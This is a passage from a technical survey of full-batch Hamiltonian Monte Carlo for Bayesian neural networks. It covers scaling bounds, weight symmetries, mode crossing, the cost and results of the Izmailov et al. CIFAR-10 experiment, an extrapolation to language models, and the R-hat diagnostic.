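| Random walk | $d$ | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| Langevin | $d^{1/3}$ | $d^{4/3}$ | 100 | $10^8$ |
| HMC | $d^{1/4}$ | $d^{5/4}$ | 32 | $3.2 \times 10^7$ |

For HMC, a network with a million times more weights therefore needs steps only $(10^6)^{1/4} \approx 32$ times smaller. At the optimal acceptance rate, the Gaussian formula gives $\varepsilon = 1.9\,d^{-1/4}$, so a quarter turn takes about 15 leapfrog steps with $10^5$ weights and 464 with $10^{11}$. Dimension alone does not make HMC infeasible. Computing the gradient is a bigger problem, because each leapfrog step needs a pass over the whole training set, and developers often train a large language model for only about one pass in total.

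Dimension also explains little of why Izmailov and colleagues needed steps as small as $10^{-5}$. For a million independent Gaussian weights with the same standard deviation as their prior, the formula allows steps of 0.027, about 2,700 times larger.

### Bounds for dependent weights

A network's posterior violates the assumptions behind the $d^{-1/4}$ rule. Its weights are not independent, and Beskos and colleagues also assume that the potential energy grows at most quadratically. This growth assumption fails even for a network that multiplies two weights, because the squared error $(w_1 w_2 x - y)^2$ grows as the fourth power when both weights increase together. Leapfrog with a fixed step size is therefore unstable from any starting point far enough from the origin.

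Later theorems drop independence, and most assume instead that the posterior is log-concave, which means that $U$ is convex and has no separate valleys. The bounds also require the curvature of $U$ to lie between two positive limits everywhere. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the upper limit to the lower. For a Gaussian, $\kappa = (\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min})^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest standard deviations.

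Oberdörster (2026), in *High-probability Uniform Mixing via Dobrushin Contraction and Accelerated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, gives a heuristic for how $\kappa$ affects the cost. Crossing the widest direction takes a simulated time proportional to $\sigma_{\max}$. The energy error stays under control if the step size is proportional to $\sigma_{\min} d^{-1/4}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{leapfrog steps} \approx \sqrt{\kappa}\; d^{1/4}.$$

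The Langevin sampler forgets its direction after every step, and the same heuristic gives it about $\kappa\sqrt{d}$ steps. (The smaller power of $d$ in the table applies to independent weights.)

The proofs came long after the heuristic. In *When does Metropolized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provably outperform Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm?*, Chen, Gatmiry and Jiang (2023) lowered the bound on the number of gradients from $d^{11/12}\kappa$ to $d^{1/4}\kappa$. Oberdörster then proved a bound of $\sqrt{\kappa}\,d^{1/4}$ for a variant of HMC that partly redraws the momentum around each leapfrog step, which is a thousandfold improvement when $\kappa$ is a million. All three bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

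The bound from Chen and colleagues requires a warm start, meaning a random starting point whose distribution gives no region more than a fixed multiple of its posterior probability. A single trained network is a fixed point, so it does not qualify. Oberdörster's result also covers fixed starting points, provided they lie in a suitable region that contains nearly all the posterior probability.

Both results also require a limit on how fast the curvature of $U$ changes from place to place, using a measure that adds up the changes over all directions. If we only know a limit on the change in any single direction, this measure can grow as $\sqrt{d}$. Oberdörster's bound then grows as $\sqrt{d}$ too, so the million-fold larger network needs 1,000 times as many steps instead of 32 times.

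Cost also depends on whether the trajectory length is fixed. *A Theoretical Comparison of No-U-Turn Sampler Variants* (2026) reports that HMC with a fixed trajectory length needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ steps on Gaussian targets from a poor start, and that randomising the number of leapfrog steps reduces this to $d^{1/4}$. Izmailov and colleagues used a fixed length.

For a neural network, $\kappa$ probably matters more than $d$, and it grows with the data. $U$ sums the loss over $N$ training examples, so its curvature grows in proportion to $N$ in directions that the data determine, while the prior sets the curvature in directions that the data don't constrain. If the posterior were Gaussian, $\kappa$ would then grow as $N$ and the number of leapfrog steps as $\sqrt{N}$, and the computation for each gradient would also grow as $N$. With a training set 100 times larger, each sample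 would take about 1,000 times as much computation.

Chen and colleagues assume only an isoperimetric inequality, not log-concavity. The negative log posterior can therefore be non-convex in places, but the posterior cannot have bottlenecks, meaning that any surface that divides it into two sizeable parts must carry substantial density. A network's posterior may not satisfy even this weaker condition.

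### Settings that compute the same function

Swapping two hidden units changes neither the network's function nor the posterior density. If the posterior were log-concave, the density halfway between the original and swapped settings would be at least as high. But at that midpoint the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit. If fitting the data requires both units, the density there is lower and the posterior is not log-concave.

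Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, count these equivalent settings. A layer of $M$ units has $M!$ orderings. If the units apply the tanh function, there are also sign flips: since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit changes nothing. A network with several hidden layers has at least

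$$\prod_{\text{layers}} M!\; 2^M$$

equivalent settings. One layer of 100 tanh units has $100! \approx 9.3 \times 10^{157}$ orderings and $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ sign patterns, or $1.2 \times 10^{188}$ combinations.

Under the usual Gaussian prior, these copies all have the same posterior probability and give the same outputs. Wiese and colleagues show that integrating over a single copy gives the full Bayesian model average, apart from a negligible set of borderline cases. A chain confined to one copy therefore does not need to visit the other $10^{188}$ to estimate that average.

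The copies do, however, make any summary of the weights themselves unreliable. Because of the sign symmetry, the posterior mean of every weight attached to a tanh unit is exactly zero, so a network built from the mean weights would output a constant.

Wiese and colleagues tried removing the symmetries after sampling. Their algorithm first uses the sign flips to fold the weight space in half. It then clusters the weight vectors of individual units across samples and assigns each cluster to one position in the layer. In a network with three hidden units, a posterior that had looked highly multimodal collapsed to a single peak on one synthetic data set. On another, three peaks remained, each representing a different curve through the data, so an approximation around one peak would have missed the other two curves.

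Larger networks seem to have far more distinct solutions. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 from different random starts. They measured how much each pair's predictions disagreed on test images. Every pair disagreed by nearly the same amount, and they concluded that training two similar networks is extremely unlikely. Permutations cannot explain the disagreement, since they leave predictions unchanged.

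Laurent and colleagues also removed symmetries, by sorting the units and scaling their weights to unit length. They then measured how far several low-compute approximations were from a set of 1,000 trained networks, which stood in for the posterior. Approximations built around ten separately trained networks came closer than those built around one, with or without the symmetries. However, because the reference set contained trained networks rather than posterior samples, the test favours methods that start from trained networks.

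Their calibration results, which do not depend on that reference, show that covering more of the posterior's peaks does not by itself ensure calibration. On CIFAR-100, all four approximations that they tried with both one network and ten were more accurate with ten, but the ECE fell for two and rose for the other two. For the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained network, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.2% while the ECE rose from 1.4% to 7.8%.

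### Flat directions

Permutations and sign flips give isolated copies, but ReLU units have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The likelihood is therefore constant along curves in weight space, while a Gaussian prior varies along them because it penalises the sum of squared weights. Laurent and colleagues prove that this sum has a single minimum among the rescaled versions of a network, but the small networks they trained with weight decay never reached it.

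These curves can slow a sampler down. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$, both positive, and the data fix the product $ab$ near 1. The posterior is then a curved valley whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. The valley is about half as wide at $a = 3$ and $b = 1/3$ as at $a = b = 1$, so a step size that works well there may be too large further out. Exploring the valley adds little to the predictions because every point along its floor gives the same function.

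Other flat directions change the function, but not on the training data. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on one example, with inputs $(1, 1)$ and label 1. The data determine $w_1 + w_2$, but only the prior constrains $w_1 - w_2$. Posterior samples therefore nearly agree on the input $(1, 1)$ but vary as widely as under the prior on $(1, -1)$, where the prediction is $w_1 - w_2$. A network with more weights than training labels has many such directions. A sampler has to cover them fully because they provide the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They are also the widest directions of the posterior, so they raise $\kappa$.

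### Crossing between separate modes

A mode is a peak of the posterior together with the region around it. Missing a mode harms predictions if its networks compute functions the chain has not already sampled. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, studied how long HMC takes to move between modes. Their main example is an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with means $-1$ and $1$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

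The motion conserves total energy, so the particle can cross only if its energy exceeds the potential at the midpoint. That barrier is $1/(2\sigma^2) - \log 2$ above the bottom of either well. Within a well, the total energy exceeds a height $B$ with probability of about $e^{-B}$, so the share of trajectories with enough energy to cross is roughly

$$2\,e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is one trajectory in 130,000 for $\sigma = 0.2$ and one in $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ for $\sigma = 0.1$. Mangoubi and colleagues prove that the convergence rates of HMC and of a random walk both fall as $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ when each is tuned to a single mode. HMC loses its advantage because the gradient inside one mode gives no information about the other.

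With a million weights, the particle has a kinetic energy of about 500,000, which might seem enough to clear any barrier. But that energy is spread over a million directions, at an average of half a unit each, and only the part along the route to the other mode helps. Mangoubi and colleagues give a bound that holds in any dimension. For a region $S$, posterior density $\pi$ and trajectory length $\tau$,

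$$P(\text{leave } S \text{ in one iteration}) \le \frac{\tau}{2}\;\frac{\int_{\partial S} \pi}{\pi(S)},$$

where the integral runs over the boundary of $S$. If the boundary carries little density, the chain rarely leaves. Longer trajectories raise the bound only in proportion to their length, and their cost rises in the same proportion. These results assume exact simulation of the motion, although Mangoubi and colleagues expect leapfrog to behave similarly. They also note that HMC can still beat a random walk when exploring a long, thin mode takes more time than crossing between modes.

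For a neural network, the height of a barrier depends on the amount of data, because $U$ is a sum over training examples. With 50,000 examples, a rise of only 0.01 in average loss along a path makes a barrier of 500, and the corresponding factor $e^{-500}$ is about $10^{-217}$.

Such barriers may be avoidable, however. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) describes the evidence for mode connectivity, the finding that paths of low loss often join networks from separate training runs. These paths are usually curved. When every point on the straight line between two networks also has low loss, this is called linear mode connectivity. Researchers now usually permute the units of one network to match the other before testing for it, because some barriers between trained networks result from how their units happen to be ordered.

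A path of low loss can still be hard for a sampler to follow. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) constructed such paths between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply in between. Higher curvature narrows the low-loss region around a path, which gives it less volume, and therefore less probability, than a wider region with the same minimum loss.

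Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate this with the potential $U = g(y)\,x^2/2$, where $y$ is the position along the path and $g$ the curvature across it. Integrating over $x$ leaves a density for $y$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. (They print $1/g$ because they drop a factor of one half.) With many directions across the path, these factors multiply. If the curvature rises by 10% in 1,000 directions, the density along the path falls by a factor of $1.1^{500}$, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$, even though the loss along the path stays the same.

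The experiments used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, not HMC. When training started partway along a path and was confined to it, the weights drifted back to the ends, and smaller batches and higher learning rates sped up the drift. The volume argument also applies to HMC, since HMC visits regions in proportion to their probability. But typical posterior samples have a much higher loss than trained networks, and wider paths may exist at that loss. Theory does not settle whether real HMC chains get stuck, so this needs direct tests.

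### Running many chains

If chains cannot cross between modes, running many chains from different starting points can still find several modes. Wiese and colleagues give a bound on how many chains are enough. In their example, a new chain ends up in one of three functionally different modes, with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and they calculate that 1,274 chains find all three with a probability of about 99%. Far fewer would be enough, because the chance that $n$ chains all miss the rarest mode is $0.92^n$, which falls below 1% at 56 chains. In practice, nobody knows the number of modes or their probabilities beforehand.

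They tested the recipe on nine small regression data sets, comparing one sample from each of 1,274 chains with 1,274 samples from a single chain. For a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, the log predictive densities agreed to within their standard errors on seven of the nine data sets. The largest difference was on a data set about yachts, where many chains scored 3.31 and one chain scored 0.15. A single chain was therefore often good enough, but sometimes failed badly. Each of the many chains ran 1,024 warm-up iterations before its one sample, which would take a great deal of computation for a large network.

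Finding every mode is also not sufficient, because if chains never move between modes, the share of chains in each mode depends on where they started and not on the mode's posterior probability. Suppose one mode has 90% of the posterior and predicts an event with probability 0.9, while another has 10% and predicts it with probability 0.1. The correct average is 0.82, but chains split evenly between the modes give 0.5. Deep ensembles have the same weighting problem.

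### A network posterior that is easier to sample

For one kind of network, separate modes need not make sampling slow. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, consider networks with a single hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\, \psi(w_k \cdot x),$$

where $K$ is the number of hidden units and $\psi$ is a smooth activation function such as tanh. The outer weights $c_k$ are fixed at $V/K$ or $-V/K$ for some constant $V$, and only the inner weights $w_k$ are random. Each $w_k$ has as many entries as there are inputs, $p$. Its prior is uniform over vectors whose absolute entries add up to at most 1. The likelihood uses squared error multiplied by a constant $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the data less influence.

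The posterior for $w$ can have many modes because $\psi$ is curved, which can make $U$ bend downwards. McDonald and Barron add an auxiliary number $\xi_{ik}$ for every training example $i$ and hidden unit $k$, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $w_k \cdot x_i$ and variance $1/\rho$. If the $\xi_{ik}$ are known, the potential for the weights gains the term

$$\frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{i,k} \big(\xi_{ik} - w_k \cdot x_i\big)^2,$$

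which bends upwards. With $\rho$ large enough, it outweighs every downward bend, and the distribution of $w$ given $\xi$ is log-concave. One can then draw $\xi$ from its own distribution and $w$ given $\xi$, and the result is an exact draw from the original posterior with all its modes.

This helps only if $\xi$ is easy to sample too. McDonald and Barron prove that, after a slight restriction of its range, the distribution of $\xi$ is log-concave when

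$$Kp \ge C(\beta N)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad K\,\big[\log(2Kp) + \log(1/\delta)\big] \le \beta N,$$

where $C$ depends on $V$, the activation function and the size of the labels, and $\delta$ is at most 0.05. The number of weights must therefore be at least of the order of the squared number of examples, while the number of hidden units must stay below the number of examples. Only a very large number of inputs satisfies both. For 1,000 examples with $\beta = 1$ and $V = 1$, the most favourable constants in the theorem allow at most 44 hidden units and require about 3.6 million inputs.

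McDonald and Barron suggest reaching such numbers by copying each input many times, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged but changes the prior. With $r$ copies, an input's effect on the network depends on the sum of $r$ weights, and the standard deviation of that sum shrinks as $1/\sqrt{r}$. Going from 100 inputs to 3.6 million takes 36,000 copies of each, which makes the prior on each sum about 190 times narrower and pulls the network's outputs towards a constant.

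The theorem also does not guarantee good predictions. McDonald and Barron bound the prediction error separately, but under a discrete prior that restricts the inner weights to a grid with spacing $1/G$. They could not combine these bounds with their proof of fast sampling under the discrete prior, because the bounds need a coarse grid, with $GK$ of smaller order than $N$, while the proof needs a fine one, with $G$ of larger order than $N$. They conjecture that $Kp \ge C\beta N$ would be enough for log-concavity, which would be much easier to satisfy. They leave the choice of sampler, its step size and the condition number to future work. Each gradient for $\xi$ also requires a separate sampling run over $w$. *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) samples the hidden units one at a time, each from its own posterior. With a Gaussian prior of small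 enough variance, the distribution of $\xi$ is then log-concave for any number of inputs, but the result is no longer a draw from the joint posterior over all the weights.

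## The largest full-batch experiment and what it cost

Izmailov and colleagues, at New York University and Google, tried to sample the posterior of a realistic network as accurately as they could, regardless of the computation required. Earlier full-batch attempts had mostly used small networks, small data sets and at most 100 leapfrog steps per sample, while theirs used tens of thousands of steps. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger full-batch HMC run. Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, still call the exact method computationally prohibitive on realistic data sets, and *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) calls it impractical for large data sets.

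### How they ran it

The main network was ResNet-20-FRN, the 20-layer image classifier with filter response normalization. Izmailov and colleagues sampled its posterior on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They give no parameter count, but the layers of the standard ResNet-20 design add up to about 270,000 weights. A second network, CNN-LSTM, combined convolutional and recurrent layers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It had far more weights than there were training reviews.

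Each run used 512 of Google's TPU devices. Every device held a copy of the current weights and a fixed share of the training data. At each leapfrog step, every device computed the gradient on its share, and the devices then combined their results into the exact full-batch gradient. The images had to divide evenly among the devices, so the researchers used a random 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, or 80 per device. The methods they compared with HMC used the same subset.

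They chose the prior variance and step size by validation accuracy. For images, the prior variance was 1/5, a standard deviation of 0.447. The quarter-turn rule then gives a trajectory length of 0.702, or 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample with a step size of $10^{-5}$. For the film reviews, the variance was 1/40, which gives 24,836 steps. One image sample took about an hour, and one text sample took 105 seconds.

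They ran three chains per data set from different random starts and discarded the first 50 iterations of each. They kept the next 240 iterations per chain on CIFAR-10, 40 on CIFAR-100, and 400 on IMDB. The CIFAR-10 average therefore uses 720 samples. If the chains accepted proposals at the 72.2% rate measured in the step-size test, only about 520 of those are distinct, because a rejection repeats the previous weights.

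### Sixty million epochs

An epoch is one pass over the training set. A leapfrog step needs one full-batch gradient, so it costs about one epoch. Izmailov and colleagues give the cost of the CIFAR-10 run as $5 \cdot 10^7$ epochs in one place and as over 60 million in another, and burn-in accounts for the difference:

$$3 \times 240 \times 70{,}248 \approx 50.6 \text{ million}, \qquad 3 \times 290 \times 70{,}248 \approx 61.1 \text{ million}.$$

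| CIFAR-10 run | Epochs | Multiple of one trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 500 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 50 |
| One HMC sample | 70,248 | 140 |
| HMC, kept samples only | 50.6 million | 101,000 |
| HMC with burn-in | 61.1 million | 122,000 |

A single HMC sample takes almost as much compute as three ensembles of 50 networks. The entire run takes as much as about 2,400 such ensembles. At an hour per iteration, one chain takes 12 days on the 512 devices, which could run up to three chains in parallel. The other methods ran on eight devices.

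The step-size test suggests that the experiment could have used about a third as many leapfrog steps, but a threefold reduction is small next to a factor of 2,400. Allowing for rejections, the chain takes about 97,000 leapfrog steps per accepted proposal at a step size of $10^{-5}$ and about 30,000 at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Increasing the step size to $10^{-4}$ doesn't reduce the number further, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ spoiled the predictions. The acceptance rates behind these figures come from chains that ignored rejections, so a properly corrected chain might accept less often.

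Shorter trajectories would also save computation per sample, but Izmailov and colleagues found that they made predictions worse. They also found that, with total computation fixed, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

### Accuracy and calibration on familiar data

The comparison included approximations to the posterior that take less compute. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) are samplers that use mini-batch gradients and skip the acceptance step. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight by optimization. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images over three runs.

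| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% ± 0.25 |
| SGHMC with a cyclical learning rate | 89.63% ± 0.37 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% ± 0.32 |
| SGLD | 89.32% ± 0.23 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% ± 0.10 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% ± 0.27 |
| One network | 83.44% ± 1.14 |

HMC made 37% fewer errors than a single network and 10% fewer than the ensemble, but it did not beat the mini-batch samplers by more than the noise between runs. Cyclical SGHMC reached the same accuracy in 10,000 epochs per chain, while one HMC chain took 20 million. Accuracy alone therefore does not justify the extra computation for exact sampling, although cyclical SGHMC's predictions still differed from HMC's on individual images.

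HMC's 89.64% is also not a high score for this architecture. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports 92.22% for an ordinary ResNet-20 trained on all 50,000 images with data augmentation. HMC had to run without augmentation, and in this case losing it hurt accuracy more than averaging over the posterior helped. The comparison is not clean, since the training sets and normalization layers also differ. Still, the single network is more accurate and takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

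HMC achieved better log-likelihood than single networks, deep ensembles, SGLD and variational inference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. The methods differed much less in ECE. Single networks had the worst ECE on the image data, and the others were close together, with variational inference especially good on CIFAR-100.

In the reliability diagram for CIFAR-10, single networks were very overconfident, while all the other methods were somewhat underconfident. Deep ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated, and HMC was more underconfident than either. So the method that sampled the posterior most carefully did not give the best-calibrated predictions, even on test images from the same source as the training images. HMC's better log-likelihood doesn't contradict this, because log-likelihood depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

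The averaged HMC predictions could be uncertain even when many of the individual networks were confident. Izmailov and colleagues tracked the predictions of 100 samples from one chain on eight test images. For some images, every sample gave the true class a probability near 1. For others, the probability jumped between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from sample to sample, so individual networks were often confidently wrong. The disagreement term in the entropy formula measures this variation. A handful of samples would therefore be a poor substitute for several hundred on the images where uncertainty matters.

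### Detecting images of the wrong kind

A system that flags unfamiliar inputs needs its confidence to drop on them. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues took the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from two other datasets: CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar but show other classes, and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random outside image. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

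| Outside images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are detectors built for this task. ODIN slightly alters the input and rescales the outputs of an ordinary network to widen the gap in confidence. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those of the training classes.

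HMC beat the deep ensemble on both sets, but only by 0.004 on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, HMC put the pair in the wrong order 12% of the time, even though this should be the easy case because house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles. The Mahalanobis method did so 1% of the time. A specialised detector is therefore better for this job, and it needs far less compute.

The test used only the confidence of the averaged prediction. Disagreement between posterior samples might better separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

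HMC did worse than the ensemble on test images corrupted by noise, blur and the like, which is evidence against the idea that exact sampling makes a model safer when conditions change.

### The same method on a language model

To see what HMC would require for a modern network, take a language model with a billion weights and a training set of 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight and token, so one epoch costs

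$$6 \times 10^9 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}.$$

Ordinary training would need about one such pass. If HMC needs the same 70,248 leapfrog steps as on CIFAR-10, one sample costs

$$70{,}248 \times 1.2 \times 10^{20} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

The computation needed for one posterior sample of the small model could instead train 70,000 copies of it, or one network with 265 billion weights on 5.3 trillion tokens, at the same ratio of 20 tokens per weight. A run of 870 iterations, as long as the one on CIFAR-10, would take $7.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations.

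By the same kind of count, ResNet-20 needs about 240 million operations per image for a gradient, so the whole 61-million-epoch CIFAR-10 run took roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is enough for five leapfrog steps of the language model.

Time is a separate obstacle. If 10,000 processors each sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a pass over the data would take 30 seconds, a sample 24 days and a chain of 290 iterations 19 years. More processors can shorten each pass, up to a point, but they can't run the leapfrog steps in parallel, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

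The weakest assumption here is the number of steps. The scaling rules for HMC suggest that it is too low:

- Going from 270,000 weights to a billion shrinks the step size by a factor of about 8 under the $d^{1/4}$ rule.
- Going from 40,960 images to 20 billion tokens adds a factor of about 700, if the number of steps grows as the square root of the number of examples and each token counts as one.

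Together these would raise the computation for one sample to about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, though the second factor comes from a Gaussian approximation that may be far off. A narrower prior would reduce the computation by shortening the trajectory. With a prior standard deviation of 0.02 and the same step size, a sample would take 3,142 steps and $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is still 3,000 times the computation of ordinary training.

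The amount of data changes the answer most. Suppose the billion-weight model is already trained and we want the posterior after fine-tuning on a million tokens. An epoch then takes $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, and 70,248 steps take $4.2 \times 10^{20}$, about three and a half times as many as the original training. That is expensive for one sample, but a large developer could pay for it. Full-batch HMC is infeasible for pretraining data sets under any of these assumptions. For small data sets, its feasibility depends on how many steps sampling the posterior takes, which nobody has measured for a large language model.

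Izmailov and colleagues call HMC impractical in most realistic settings. They present it as a reference for judging methods that need less compute, and they have released their code and samples for others to use.

### Where full-batch HMC is practical

The method is practical when both the network and the data set are small. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on five standard regression problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, with at most about a thousand weights, and each experiment needed only one graphics processor. Over 20 random splits of each data set, HMC usually had both the lowest error and the best log-likelihood.

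*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) used HMC to sample a modest image classifier, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A chain of 100 iterations took about two hours, and 100 samples were typically enough for predictive performance to settle.

Bayesian optimization is a natural use for full-batch HMC because its data sets are tiny. It searches for the best settings, such as a material's composition, when each test is slow or expensive. After each test, a statistical model called a surrogate predicts the outcomes of untried settings, along with its uncertainty, and the algorithm uses both to pick the next setting. With about 100 data points, a full-batch gradient takes very little computation, and refitting the surrogate usually takes far less time than the next test.

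Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) compared several kinds of surrogate on synthetic and real problems in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*. Among ordinary networks with a distribution over all their weights, HMC generally found better settings than SGHMC or deep ensembles. The ensembles did surprisingly poorly but improved much more when the algorithm could run more tests, which suggests they need more data. So the usual advice to prefer an ensemble over a sampler doesn't carry over to very small data sets.

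HMC's success there did not always come from better uncertainty. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which puts a distribution directly on functions and needs no sampling of weights. Li and colleagues built hybrids that took the mean prediction from one surrogate and the uncertainty from another. HMC often had the better mean, while the Gaussian process had the better uncertainty. They also found that HMC's uncertainty changed markedly with the network's prior variance, depth and width. So even where sampling is easy, someone still has to choose a model with a sensible posterior.

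Engineers use HMC for networks that replace slow physical simulations. *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (Pasparakis, Graham-Brady and Shields, 2024) trained a network to predict the stress at every point of a material from an image of its internal structure. The paper tested it on a fibre-reinforced composite and a metal-like material made of many crystals. HMC and one variational method gave consistent uncertainty estimates. The estimates from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, depended strongly on how the researchers set it up.

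Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, worked with neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another one. Theirs learned to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, from the initial state of the fluid. It had 172,401 weights, fewer than ResNet-20, and they found HMC on all of them computationally prohibitive. Their way round this has three steps:

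1. Fit an independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to every weight by variational inference.
2. Score each weight by how much its uncertainty moves the network's output $f$ on the $N$ training inputs:

$$S_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2.$$

3. Run HMC on the highest-scoring weights, which together account for 90% of the total, and fix the others at $\mu_i$.

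For Burgers' equation, this left 28,214 weights. At the same step size, HMC accepted 87% of proposals on the reduced problem and 10% on the full one. Reaching 80% acceptance on the full problem required steps five times smaller. The $d^{1/4}$ rule predicts a factor of only 1.6 from the change in dimension, so fixing the other weights probably removed some of the posterior's narrowest directions.

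The reduced HMC's mean prediction had an average relative error of 7.5%, compared with 3.8% for variational inference alone. Thiagarajan and colleagues did not run full HMC at this size, so nobody knows how much uncertainty the 144,187 fixed weights would have added. The scores also use only training inputs, so a weight that matters mainly for inputs unlike the training data gets a low score and is fixed. This removes uncertainty from predictions on those unfamiliar inputs, where a user would most want it.

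When computation is limited, researchers often shorten the trajectory. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) restricted HMC to a four-layer network and 10,000 images of handwritten digits because the method scaled poorly. It used 20 leapfrog steps of 0.001 per sample, for a trajectory length of 0.02, compared with 0.70 in the CIFAR-10 run. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) used only three leapfrog steps at a time to move a population of weight settings, for networks of 61,706 and 96,658 weights. Even with so few steps, using a constant batch of 500 images instead of the full training set made the digit experiment about 20 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. With trajectories this short, HMC loses most of its advantage over a random walk, and we can infer little from such runs about what long trajectories would give.

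Sampling fewer weights can work without a scoring step. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, trained a small network, then ran HMC on its first hidden layer with the other weights fixed. The uncertainty looked as good as with HMC on all the weights, and the run was about seven times faster. They also argue that there is much less reason to sample every weight if even impractical amounts of computation can't represent the posterior faithfully, and they believe it can't.

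## Tests of whether the chains reached the posterior

HMC is guaranteed to sample from the posterior only in the limit of infinitely many iterations, and the CIFAR-10 average uses three chains of 240 iterations each. Nobody can check those samples against the true posterior, because no other method can compute it for a network of that size. Researchers can still compare the chains with one another, or test samplers on artificial networks for which part of the correct answer is known mathematically.

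### How R-hat compares chains

R-hat is the standard diagnostic for comparing chains. It takes one quantity at a time, for example the probability that the sampled networks give to "cat" on one test image. Let $W$ be the variance of that probability within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let $V$ be the variance of the chains' averages. With $N$ samples per chain, and apart from small corrections for sampling noise, Izmailov and colleagues compute

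$$\hat{R} = \frac{\frac{N-1}{N}\,W + V}{W}.$$

The numerator estimates the variance of the whole distribution. If all the chains draw independent samples from the same distribution, $V$ is about $W/N$ and the ratio is about 1. If each chain is stuck in its own region, the chain averages lie further apart, which raises $V$ and the ratio.

Suppose three chains each have 240 samples with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that $W = 0.01$. If their averages are 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, then $V = 0.0001$ and R-hat is 1.01. If the averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then $V = 0.01$ and R-hat is 2.

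R-hat measures disagreement between chains relative to $W$, so it can stay low despite large disagreement if the samples vary a lot. For example, if the samples for an image jump between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and three chains have averages of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, R-hat is 1.06. That looks fine, although the first and third chains may well predict different classes. With 240 independent samples per chain, the averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, much less than the gaps between them here.

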